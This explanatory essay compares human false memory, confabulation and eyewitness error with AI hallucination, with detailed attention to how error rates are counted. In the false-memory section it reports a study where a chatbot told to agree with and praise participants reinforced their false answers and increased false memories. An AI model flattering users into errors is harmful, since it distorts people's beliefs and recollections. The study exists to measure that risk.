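# Human confabulation and false memory as a reference standard for AI reliability

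## What it means to judge AI by human error

People misremember events, invent reasons for what they did and feel surer of their answers than their record warrants. AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also state falsehoods in a confident tone, and whoever uses one has to decide how many to tolerate. One approach is to judge the model against human error. Nobody expects a witness or a doctor to be right every time, the reasoning goes, so a model that errs no more often than they do is reliable enough.

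Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of this comparison in May 2025. Gülen's *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do* (2025) reports that he was speaking at a press briefing at the company's first developer event, in San Francisco. Amodei said "It really depends on how you measure it", but he suspected that models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways". Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) quotes these words from a TechCrunch report. The condition about measurement matters most, because a different measure can reverse the result.

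In the undated post *Humans versus Machines*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that human error is irrelevant to judging AI. He writes that people say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders, while a language model reconstructs which words are likely in a given context. In his view, that process produces both true and false sentences, and would produce some errors even with perfect training data. Marcus wants machines that reason and plan reliably, and he argues that the fact that people also make mistakes "in no way takes away from" the limits of the current approach.

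Amodei and Marcus could both be right, because Amodei's claim is about how often models err, while Marcus's is about why they err and what engineers should aim for. Marcus's claim about causes has held up only in part. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that training a model to predict the next word creates pressure towards falsehoods even when the training text contains none, which is close to what Marcus says. But they attribute the problem's persistence through later training to tests that reward guessing, and developers can change those tests. Marcus also holds that models cannot check their own work. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice, compare the two answers and decline to reply when they disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.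 *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes systems that usually reply that they do not know when they cannot answer a factual question correctly. Marcus's blanket description of the technology is therefore out of date, but the argument about what engineers should aim for does not depend on it.

### The terms

A false memory is a sincere recollection of an event that did not happen, or of a detail that was not there. *Toward a Psychology of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat, Goldsmith and Pansky, 2000) groups false memory with other memory errors, such as combining features of separate events, distorting what one saw, recalling the gist instead of the detail, and misjudging one's own memory. Confabulation is a false statement that someone produces to fill a gap in memory or knowledge, without knowing it is false or intending to deceive.

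In AI, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, gave three different titles, all wrong. Some authors prefer to call every such error a confabulation. Others reserve that word for answers that a model gives without the knowledge to support them, and that may therefore change arbitrarily when someone repeats the question. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word in this narrower sense, which fits the three dissertation titles well.

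The two human terms, confabulation and false memory, require sincerity, while the AI term describes only the output, so human and AI error rates are hard to compare. The human rate is higher if it includes every falsehood told in a confident tone, including lies, boasts and sales talk, than if it includes only honest mistakes.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A well-calibrated person who says "60% sure" a hundred times is right about sixty times. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) point out in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* that someone who puts 50% on every answer and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are right.

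Under a parity standard, an AI system is acceptable if it errs no more than the reference human, the person it is compared with, such as an average driver, a careful driver or a specialist. Under a superhuman standard, it must err clearly less. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) treats parity as a minimum, requiring a system that decides on state aid, diagnoses sepsis or informs a criminal sentence to meet "(at least) the same standard" as the social worker, nurse or judge.

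Neither rule yields a number by itself. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) examine the European Union's demand that high-risk AI systems reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". They list what a comparison with people leaves open: whether to use the average person or the best one, whether the system must match or outperform that person, by what margin, and on one measure or all of them. The standard also depends on the system's job. In their running example, a program looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-up, they would require it to outperform dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level may be enough.

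### What a fair comparison has to fix

The claim that "AI errs less than people" is neither true nor false until someone has specified the task, the humans used for comparison, the test conditions, what counts as an error, how much each error matters, and the denominator of the error rate.

The choice of task can decide whether a model or a person looks more reliable. Kalai and colleagues show, in a simplified setting, that a model trained only to predict the next word will get wrong at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The same model would therefore have very different error rates on a quiz about capitals and a quiz about strangers' birthdays. A person might well get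 more capitals wrong than birthdays of close relatives.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticizes "human-level" claims for depending on the benchmark and on who took the test. On one set of doctoral-level science questions, experts in the field averaged about 70%, while the leading models of the time scored 85 to 88%. The general public would presumably have scored much lower, making the models look better still. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing a system with a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and reporting the percentage it outperforms. This is a sensible way to assess a general-purpose system, but a model can score above the median of such a sample and still be a poor substitute for a pharmacist.

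It is hard to test people and AI systems under equal conditions. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving both the same instructions, response format and access to tools. They also recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including any tools its makers have built in. They concede that this is awkward, because psychologists normally restrict tools and few people would say that using a calculator makes someone more intelligent. A model that can search the web should be compared with a person who can do the same, because comparing it with someone who answers from memory measures the value of the search engine as much as anything else.

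A human baseline is the measured performance of a specific group of people on a specific task under specific conditions, but published baselines often leave out the conditions. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, evaluators should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, and any important difference between the human test and the machine's. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, but only one states a time limit, so the other 48 would fall short of the STREAM standard whatever else they report.

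Judging AI by human error also requires deciding what counts as an error. People who are unsure often give a vaguer answer, which Koriat and Goldsmith call a change of grain size. A witness who cannot name the make of a car can say "something dark, with four doors" and be right. An examiner could score that answer as correct, partly correct or a non-answer, but should score a model's vague answers the same way.

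Simple error counts also hide how serious the errors are. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite an app whose makers claim 99.8% accuracy in detecting melanoma. The disease is so rare in the general population that a program that always reports "no melanoma" could score about as well, since accuracy weighs a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. Kalai and colleagues note that a language model does less harm by inventing the expansion of an acronym than by inventing a lift's capacity limit. In law, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that the tolerable rate of fabricated citations differs between an exploratory research memo and a brief filed in court. Business Today recounts that, shortly before Amodei's remark, Claude produced a false citation in one of Anthropic's own court filings and the company's lawyers had to apologise. *From Process to Evidence* also reports pro bono legal organisations'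 concern that AI tools are "confidently wrong" and that people see them as more reliable. If so, readers may miss an AI's error more easily than a colleague's, and AI could do more harm than people at the same error rate.

### The denominator

Psychologists had worked out how a memory score depends on its denominator before language models existed. Koriat and Goldsmith separate the quantity of a memory report from its accuracy. Quantity is the percentage of what there was to remember that the person recalled, and accuracy is the percentage of what the person reported that is true. Suppose five people were present at an event and a witness correctly names three of them. Quantity is 60% and accuracy is 100%. If the witness also names someone who was not there, accuracy drops to 75% and quantity stays at 60%.

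For a test of $N$ questions on which someone answers $n$ and gets $c$ right, two measures keep these matters apart:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{n}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy of answers given} = \frac{c}{n}$$

Their product, $c/N$, is the share of all questions answered correctly. Koriat and Goldsmith call this "quantity", while AI benchmarks usually call it "accuracy". When the rules require an answer to every question, coverage is 100% and the two kinds of accuracy are equal. They can differ when the rules allow abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know".

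Take an invented case with 100 questions. A answers 40 of them and gets 38 right. B answers all 100 and gets 70 right.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 40% | 100% |
| Accuracy of answers given | 95% | 70% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 38% | 70% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 2% | 30% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 3% | 100% |

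B answers more questions and gets more of them right, but A's answers are more likely to be correct. If A is a person and B a model, the model meets a standard of human parity on the number of right answers but not on the reliability of the answers it gives. These figures don't establish which of them knows more, because A left 60 questions unanswered. If an examiner made A answer those questions, A would need to get 33 of them right to overtake B.

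The unusual measure in the last row of the table is in current use. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, defines "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including abstentions and partial answers. Its benchmark paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), keeps this figure separate from accuracy, and *Jais 3* reports one minus the same fraction. The measure describes what a model does when it does not know the answer, but not how often that happens. A model that answered every question and missed one in a hundred would have a hallucination rate of 100%. The rate is therefore not comparable to a human error rate calculated over all questions.

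Real models behave much like A and B. OpenAI compared two of its older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini was slightly ahead on the usual benchmark score, but only about 24% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B gave satisfactory responses to exactly the same share of questions, 38.80%, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%, because Llama abstained more. Abstention also leaves questions unanswered, and one model in the same benchmark declined to answer 55.93% of them.

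Which of A and B is better depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Let a right answer earn one point, an abstention nothing, and a wrong answer lose $L$ points. A then scores $38 - 2L$ and B scores $70 - 30L$, so B leads as long as $L$ is below 8/7, or about 1.14. At $L = 1$ B wins by 40 to 36. At $L = 3$ A has 32 points and B has minus 20. The same arithmetic tells a test-taker when to speak. An answer with probability $p$ of being right gains $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is positive only if

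$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If a test gives one point for a right answer, zero for no answer, and deducts three for a wrong answer, a test-taker should answer only when more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

People adjust how readily they answer to the penalty for being wrong. In Koriat and Goldsmith's model of remembering, a person estimates the probability that their best answer is correct and gives it only if the estimate passes a threshold, which rises with the penalty. Their earlier experiments support this. When participants could skip questions, and lost as much for a wrong answer as they earned for a right one, their accuracy was 19 percentage points higher than when they had to answer everything, and the share of all questions they answered correctly fell by only 3 points. When a single wrong answer forfeited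 all their winnings, accuracy rose by another 15 points and the share answered correctly fell by 13. A quarter of the participants under that harsher rule made no errors at all. Even one group of people answering one set of questions therefore has no single error rate to compare a machine with. People will look less reliable on an exam that forces an answer than on a witness stand where they can say "I don't remember", so a model that may abstain needs to be compared with people who may abstain too.

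Withholding answers helps only people who can tell which of their answers are likely to be wrong. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person who gets half the answers right and whose confidence is unrelated to whether they are right. Accuracy stayed at 50% no matter how much confidence was required to give an answer, and the simulated person withheld right answers as often as wrong ones.

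## Experiments that induce false memories, and tests of ordinary recall

Psychologists have mostly studied false memory by inducing it. They have people study lists of related words, ask them misleading questions about something they saw, or tell them about a childhood event that never happened. These experiments show that healthy people can sincerely remember things that did not happen, but not how often they do so when nobody is trying to mislead them. Researchers who tested ordinary recall found far fewer errors.

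### Lists of related words

The simplest design is the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task, named after three psychologists. Participants study a list of words such as "nurse", "sick", "medicine" and "hospital". The list leaves out "doctor", the word that connects the others. When participants later write down every word they remember, many include "doctor".

Warner, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, ran the test with 202 young adults. Participants saw ten words, one at a time, for two seconds each. They then did arithmetic for two and a half minutes to prevent rehearsal, and had 45 seconds to type the words they remembered. Over five such lists, they recalled an average of 38.7 of the 50 words they had seen and 2.13 of the five missing ones. False recall is usually divided by the number of lists,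 which gives a rate of 43%, but the missing words made up only 5% of these roughly 41 words.

The rate also depends heavily on the materials. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists and found large differences between them. The 20 most effective lists each misled between 35% and 65% of participants, or about half on average. Mak (2024), in *Data from “A Registered Report Testing the Effect of Sleep on DRM False Memory”*, cut those 20 lists to eight words each, showed all 160 words before a single test, and got a rate of only 12.9% from 488 young adults. But participants made many other errors. Those who took the test 12 hours later, after a night's sleep, recalled about 17 of the 160 words and typed nearly seven others that were neither on the lists nor among the missing words, so at least 28% of what they typed was wrong.

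The review *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* reports that the effect appears after as few as four or five related words and can last for weeks or months, and that participants tend to be highly confident in these errors. Warning people about the missing word beforehand makes the error less common but does not eliminate it. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* notes that in some tests where participants pick out the studied words from a longer set instead of recalling them, they accept the missing word as often as the words they saw.

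One explanation is that reading related words brings "doctor" to mind, and people later mistake their own thought for something they read. Another is that people store the general meaning of a list separately from its exact words, and rely on the meaning once the words have faded. Some psychologists see false memory as a side effect of a useful ability to generalise from experience. Warner and colleagues tested that idea by also giving their participants other tasks. Participants with a better memory for detail made fewer false recalls. Once the researchers accounted for this, the ability to generalise made no further difference.

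### Misleading questions

In the 1970s the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed that the wording of a question can change what a witness reports. She and a colleague, Palmer, had people watch a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. The estimates differed markedly depending on whether the question used "collided", "bumped", "contacted" or "hit". In a later version, the questioner slips a false detail into a question and then checks whether the witness remembers it.

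Loftus also co-authored an early study in which a chatbot asked the questions. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. A control group went straight to the memory test. Everyone else first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of these was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot. Each of them answered in a written survey, to a chatbot that followed a fixed script, or to a chatbot running on a language model, which also commented on their answers. All participants took the memory test right away and again a week later.

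| Questioning before the test | False memories right away | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot using a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These figures are the average number of false details that a participant accepted, divided by five, although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe them as the share of users who were misled. Nobody had misled the control group, yet its participants still accepted about one false detail in ten. Participants who used the language-model chatbot had 3.4 times as many false memories as the control group at first, but only 1.8 times as many after a week, because the control group's memories had got worse.

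The researchers had instructed this chatbot to agree with participants and reinforce what they said. If someone wrongly confirmed the detail about the car, the chatbot told them they were right, elaborated on the camera footage and praised their attention. The scripted chatbot asked the same questions without any feedback, and its results did not differ significantly from the survey's. The extra harm seems to come more from the flattery than from the chat format. The experiment had no human interviewer, so it did not test whether a police officer who praised wrong answers would have done as much damage. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a social robot gave people false information before a word-memory test. The robot's influence was comparable to a human's, and 77% of the false words ended up in participants' memories.

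### A childhood event that never happened

Misleading questions change people's memory of details of a real event, but in 1995 Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to create a memory of a whole event that never happened. They gave 24 adults four stories about their own childhoods, supposedly all from an older relative. Three were true. In the false one, the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about age five, cried, and was rescued by an elderly woman. After a written booklet and two interviews, the researchers judged that six of the 24 participants (25%) remembered the false event fully or in part.

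The result became famous, and lawyers have argued that such memories are easy to create in order to cast doubt on accusers, including the women who accused the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Critics objected that the sample was tiny and that a "partial" memory was never defined. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, therefore repeated the study with 123 people in Ireland, fixing their analysis plan in advance and publishing their data. They excluded another 63 volunteers whose relatives said they might really have got lost. Participants wrote down what they remembered of each story, then discussed the stories in two video interviews, each a week or two after the previous stage. The interviewers pressed for more with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you".

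Two coders read each account and recorded a full memory if the participant substantially remembered the event, or a partial memory if the participant showed even a minor element of remembering. Speculation alone did not count. By this standard, 15% of participants had a false memory at the written stage, 19% in the first interview and 35% in the second (8% full and 27% partial).

Before revealing the deception, the interviewers asked participants whether they remembered the event. Only 14% said yes, and another 52% said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. Even the people whom the coders had counted as having a false memory rated it as much less clear than their true memories and were less willing to testify to it in court. When the interviewers revealed that one story was false, 85% of all participants correctly identified it, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

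Murphy and colleagues had published their transcripts, so the psychologists Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin could check what the participants had said. They describe the results in Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025). They broke the suggested story into six core details: being about five years old, being lost for some time, crying, being found by an older woman, rejoining the family, and the particular shop. No participant remembered all six. People with a supposedly full memory recalled fewer than three on average, and a fifth of them did not explicitly remember being lost. Half of those with a supposed false memory described a real experience of getting lost, or something like it, which they kept separate from the suggested story. Andrews and Brewin then excluded people with such experiences, required a minimum number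 of core details, and considered whether participants said they remembered the event. Of the 43 people originally counted as having a false memory, five remained, or 4% of the full sample.

| How one counts false memories among the same 123 people | Share |
|---|---|
| Said they remembered the event or believed it had happened | 66% |
| Coders found a full or partial memory | 35% |
| Said they remembered the event | 14% |
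| Coders found a full memory | 8% |
| Met Andrews and Brewin's criteria | 4% |

Wade and colleagues defended the higher reading in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025). They argue that people rebuild memories from real experience, general knowledge and guesswork, so an account that mixes a real episode with suggested details can still be a false memory. They add that even a low rate can matter in practice. But they describe the 35% as people who developed "false beliefs or memories", which blurs the distinction between belief and memory that is central to the dispute. Murphy's coders were supposed to exclude anyone who merely believed the story.

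It is also doubtful that a second set of coders would reproduce either count. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, point to the low agreement between coders in both teams, measured with a statistic called kappa. Kappa is 0 when two coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, and researchers usually want at least 0.7 or 0.8. It was 0.60 for Murphy's coding of memories and as low as 0.49 in the reanalysis. Counting separate details was meant to make the judgement more objective, but coders still disagreed substantially about two of the six details.

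If a false memory is a sincere recollection, the participants' own yes-or-no answers deserve the most weight. They are a crude measure, but they don't depend on how a coder interprets "partial". They give a rate of about 14%, though the true figure may be slightly lower. Three of the 17 people who said they remembered the event had reported a memory of it from the start and kept to it after learning of the deception, so they may really have got lost. Without them the rate is 14 out of 120, or about 12%. The coders' 35% looks too high, partly because they were generous with true events too, finding memories of 87% of them when participants claimed to remember only 75%. Andrews and Brewin's 4% looks too low because their exclusions can remove people who combined a real episode with an invented one.

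### Other implantation studies, and real life

Other studies also give very different rates depending on how researchers separate memory from belief. Scoboria and colleagues recoded 423 memory reports from eight implantation studies using a single scheme. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016) report in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* that 22% of participants had complete or substantial false memories and 9% had partial ones. Another 23% accepted the event to some degree without remembering it. The total rate of false memory rose to 46% when the suggestion included personal details, participants had to imagine the event, and they were shown no photograph of it.

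In a 2015 study, Shaw and Porter falsely told 30 young adults that they had committed a crime as teenagers and had contact with the police. They reported that 70% developed rich false memories. Their criteria required at least ten details and a statement that the participant had believed the story, but did not separate remembering from believing. When other psychologists recoded the transcripts with two schemes that do separate them, only 26% to 30% of participants had false memories, while 43% had accepted the story or pictured it without remembering it. Lay readers agreed with the stricter coding. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence that a participant was remembering was 52 to 66 for accounts that still counted as memories, and about 20 for those reclassified as beliefs.

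Researchers also disagree about whether false memories are more or less common outside the laboratory. An earlier review by Brewin and Andrews put the share of people susceptible to false childhood memories at 15% or less. According to The Psychologist's account of the review, participants often learn to tell a plausible story that persuades the researcher but not themselves. Nash and colleagues reply that a student who meets a volunteer a few times is a weak imitation of a therapist who spends weeks suggesting buried trauma to a vulnerable client, and they expect the rate to rise with more sessions. Szojka and colleagues expect real cases to produce fewer false memories, because there is usually no trusted relative vouching for a ready-made story and because child sexual abuse is much less familiar to most children than getting lost. They cite an experiment in which children who accepted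 a false event were far more likely to "remember" being lost in a mall than having an enema. Neither side has a measured rate from real life, so an implantation rate cannot be used as an upper or lower limit on the errors of actual witnesses.

False memories can convince other people. Murphy and colleagues gave interview extracts to 1,006 mock jurors, who in 39% of cases judged that the speaker was remembering the false event. Even when speakers had said that they neither remembered the event nor believed it had happened, 58% of jurors thought it had. Szojka and colleagues object that real jurors hear cross-examination and receive instructions about credibility, while these jurors read a short extract and had no warning that it might be false. The objection is fair if the figures are applied to courts, but weaker if they are applied to everyday life, where people rarely cross-examine each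 other.

### Recall without suggestion

In *The Truth Is Out There* (2020), Nicholas Diamond, Michael Armson and Brian Levine tested recall without suggestion, using two real events whose details could be checked. One was a 30-minute audio-guided tour of art at Baycrest, a Canadian research and care centre, which the researchers staged and participants described two days later. The other was a standard, scripted procedure for fitting hospital staff with respiratory masks, which employees described at least a month later, and in some cases years later. There were 74 participants in total, according to Discover's *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory*. They described everything they could remember in their own words, and the researchers broke each account into details and checked them against the facts.

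Between 93% and 95% of the details participants recalled that could be checked were right. Older participants, and people recalling events from longer ago, remembered less, but what they remembered was just as accurate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Memories of Past Events Retain Remarkable Fidelity as We Age* reports that participants recalled about 25% of the experience at best. In the terms of the previous section, their coverage was low, but the answers they gave were highly accurate.

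The researchers also asked about 400 academics, including memory scientists, to predict the result from a description of the method. They guessed that accuracy would be around 40% at best. Diamond suggests in TheScienceBreaker's *How accurate is our memory?* that decades of experiments on the weaknesses of memory have made scientists too pessimistic. He also notes that his result is limited because nobody gave the participants false information or asked them leading questions, and there were no similar events to confuse with the ones they were describing. Two studies of two unusual events can't establish an error rate for memory in general, but they do show that error rates of 5% to 7% are possible under good conditions, which is lower than someone who had read only the implantation studies would expect.

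### Shares of people and shares of answers

Diamond also reports that 76% of participants made at least one error. So the same accounts give an error rate of 76% if one counts people and about 6% if one counts details. There is no contradiction, because a person who says many things has many chances to be wrong. If each of $n$ details has an independent probability $e$ of being wrong, the probability of at least one error is

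$$1 - (1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.06$ and $n = 23$, this comes to 76%. A chatbot that gets 6% of its statements wrong would likewise make at least one error in 76% of its 23-statement replies. Someone who compared the human error rate per detail (6%) with the chatbot's error rate per reply (76%) would conclude that people are far more reliable, even though both made errors at the same rate.

An implantation rate is even less comparable to a hallucination rate. It is the share of people who accept one particular falsehood after researchers have worked on them for weeks, whereas a hallucination rate is usually a share of answers to questions that weren't designed to mislead. Converting an implantation rate into a share of remembered events doesn't solve the problem, because that share depends on how many true and false stories the researchers chose to give each person. Participants in Murphy's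 study were each given three true stories and one false one. In the second interview, the coders found memories of 321 true events and 43 false ones, so about 12% of the remembered events were false. By the participants' own account, it was about 6%. With nine true stories per person and the same rates of remembering, the share of false memories would have been almost two-thirds lower.

In a closer counterpart to the mall study, a tester would tell a model that a trusted source had confirmed a false event, press the model for details over several sessions, and count how often it came to present the event as fact. The art tour is a better match for a test of ordinary factual reliability, provided the model can choose which details to report, as Diamond's participants could.

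## Eyewitness identification in the laboratory and in police work

The visitors who described the art tour could leave out whatever they did not remember. A witness looking at police photographs can also decline to answer, but is asked about one particular face, and a wrong answer can send an innocent person to prison. Psychologists have studied witnesses' answers in staged crimes and in real investigations.

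A lineup shows the witness one suspect among several fillers, people the police know to be innocent. A typical lineup has six members. The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler, or reject the lineup by saying that the culprit is not in it. Rejection is the right answer when the suspect is innocent.

In a laboratory study, researchers stage or film the crime, so they know who did it. They can show some participants a lineup that includes the culprit and others a lineup that does not, then count every error. But the participants know that nobody will go to prison. Police studies involve real witnesses, but usually nobody can be sure that the suspect is guilty. Researchers can still identify some errors in these studies, as Steblay and Wells (2020) explain in *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups*. A witness who picks a filler, a lineup member known to be innocent, has certainly made a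 mistake, while one who picks the suspect may be right or wrong.

### The Houston lineups

The best-known police study covers 348 lineups from robbery investigations in Houston, Texas. The officers who showed the photographs did not know which person was the suspect, a precaution called blind administration. Witnesses immediately stated their confidence as "weak tentative", "strong tentative" or "positive". The totals below are summed from the counts in Wixted and Mickes (2025), *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*.

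| Confidence | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Fillers as a share of picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 54 | 78% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 54% |
| High | 71 | 17 | 19% |
| All picks | 114 | 104 | 48% |

In the other 130 lineups, the witness picked nobody. So 104 of the 218 picks, almost half, were certainly wrong, and some of the 114 suspects picked may also have been innocent.

Police do not charge fillers, however, so a court mainly needs to know how likely a suspect is to be guilty if a witness picks him. The filler picks allow a rough estimate. In a fair lineup of six, a witness is no more likely to pick an innocent suspect than any one of the five fillers, so innocent suspects should be picked about once for every five filler picks. The 17 confident filler picks therefore suggest at most three or four confident picks of innocent suspects, which would make at least 95% of the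 71 confident suspect picks correct. By the same arithmetic, as many as 11 of the 15 low-confidence suspect picks could have been wrong.

### A model of the witness's choice

Wixted and his colleagues made a more exact estimate with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a real signal from noise. Applied to a lineup, it works like this:

1. Each face matches the witness's memory of the culprit to some degree, expressed as a number. For innocent faces, these numbers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For the culprit's face, they follow a bell curve of the same width with a higher mean, called $d'$ ("d-prime"). The better the witness's memory, the larger $d'$ is.
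2. The witness considers the face with the highest number.
3. If that number is below a minimum threshold, the witness rejects the lineup.
4. If it is above the threshold, the witness picks that face. Two higher thresholds separate low from medium confidence and medium from high.

For Houston lineups in which witnesses saw all the photographs at once, the best-fitting model had a $d'$ of 2.93 and three thresholds of 1.27, 1.73 and 2.28. With these values, a culprit's face passes the lowest threshold about 95% of the time and any one innocent face about 10% of the time. At the highest threshold, these rates fall to about 74% and 1%, so a confident pick is much stronger evidence of guilt than a hesitant one.

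The model also estimates the share of suspects who were guilty, which is possible because guilty suspects attract more than one in six picks, especially confident ones. The estimate for Houston was 35%, so about two-thirds of the lineups contained an innocent suspect. Wixted and Mickes call it the only such estimate for any real jurisdiction. To check the method, they pooled lineups from laboratory data, where the true share was known, as if they came from the police, and fitted the model again. It gave 45% where the true share was 50%, 60% where it was 61%, and 32% and 37% in two datasets where it was 35%.

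### The same question in the laboratory

Those laboratory data came from an online experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells with 6,230 participants, who saw a mock crime from one of five simulated distances between 10 and 210 feet. Each viewed one lineup of six and rated their confidence on a 100-point scale. Wixted and Mickes count ratings of 90 or more as high confidence and ratings of 60 or less as low. The lineups without the culprit had no designated innocent suspect, so Wixted and Mickes count one-sixth of the picks from those lineups as picks of an innocent suspect.

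When participants saw all six faces at once, 414 picked the guilty suspect with high confidence and an estimated 9 picked an innocent one. At low confidence the numbers were 262 and 65. The accuracy of suspect identifications was therefore

$$\frac{414}{414+9} \approx 98\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{262}{262+65} \approx 80\%.$$

Half of these lineups contained the culprit. If only 35% had, as in the Houston estimate, there would have been more innocent suspects to pick and fewer guilty ones. Let $\pi$ be the share of lineups with a guilty suspect, $g$ the rate at which witnesses pick a guilty suspect, and $i$ the rate at which they pick an innocent one. Then

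$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{picked}) = \frac{\pi g}{\pi g + (1-\pi)\, i}.$$

At high confidence, $g$ is 414 out of 1,390 lineups and $i$ is 9 out of 1,383. With $\pi = 0.35$, accuracy falls only from 98% to 96%. At low confidence, it falls from 80% to 68%. These drops come from how much evidence the police require before they put someone in a lineup, since the participants' memories are the same for both values of $\pi$.

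The laboratory and Houston results agree closely. High-confidence accuracy is about 97% in each when both ways of showing the photographs are combined and there are equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects. But that figure describes only a small part of what witnesses do. The 2,773 participants who saw all the faces at once can look very reliable or quite unreliable, depending on which of their decisions one counts.

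| Decisions counted | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions, including rejections | 2,773 | 62% |
| All picks | 1,666 | 54% |
| High-confidence picks of anyone | 483 | 86% |
| All picks of a suspect | 989 | 90% |
| High-confidence picks of a suspect | 423 | 98% |

The 98% figure covers only 15% of the lineups. It also leaves out 60 confident picks of fillers, because the police would have known at once that these were wrong. Much of the reliability comes from the fillers, because some mistaken witnesses pick a filler when they would otherwise have picked an innocent suspect.

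### Whether the police lineups were fair

Fillers draw mistaken identifications away from an innocent suspect only if the suspect does not stand out. Researchers test this by giving the witness's description to people who never saw the crime and asking them to guess who the suspect is. In a fair lineup of six, about one in six should guess right. Steblay and Wells compiled tests of 365 real lineups from eight American cities and found that 149 (41%) were significantly biased against the suspect. In over half of the 60 lineups tested in Houston, people identified the suspect more often than chance would explain.

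If such bias affected the 348 lineups in the main analysis, the estimates of accuracy are too high. For example, if innocent suspects attracted half of all picks instead of a sixth, the 17 confident filler picks could correspond to 17 innocent suspects among the 71, and accuracy could be as low as 76%.

Wixted and Mickes reply that 48 people who tried to guess the suspects in these lineups did no better than chance, and that the original study had set aside another group of Houston lineups because they were somewhat biased. Steblay and Wells object to relying on averages, because lineups biased towards the suspect and lineups biased away from the suspect can average out to look fair. Wixted and Mickes have since refitted the model so that innocent suspects could seem more familiar than fillers. The best fit showed no such bias, and the same method did detect bias in simulated data. The refitted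 model is better evidence than the guessing test, but it still estimates one average bias for all the lineups, so it could miss a mixture of lineups biased in opposite directions.

Bias also complicates the choice between showing photographs all at once and one at a time. Witnesses in Houston and in the laboratory distinguished guilty from innocent suspects better when they saw all the photographs together. But in a set of 190 police lineups from other cities, Steblay and Wells found that showing the photographs together produced almost twice as many suspect identifications from biased lineups as showing them one at a time. The advantage of showing them together may therefore depend on how well police choose the fillers.

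### Witnesses who had a poor view

American courts had increasingly accepted that a witness's confidence is a poor indicator of accuracy. John Wixted and Gary Wells challenged this in 2017 in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, arguing that high-confidence identifications are "remarkably accurate" under what they call pristine conditions. These include a fair lineup that is the first test of the witness's memory, no influence from the officer, and an immediate statement of confidence. They did not extend the claim to police forces that had not yet adopted such procedures.

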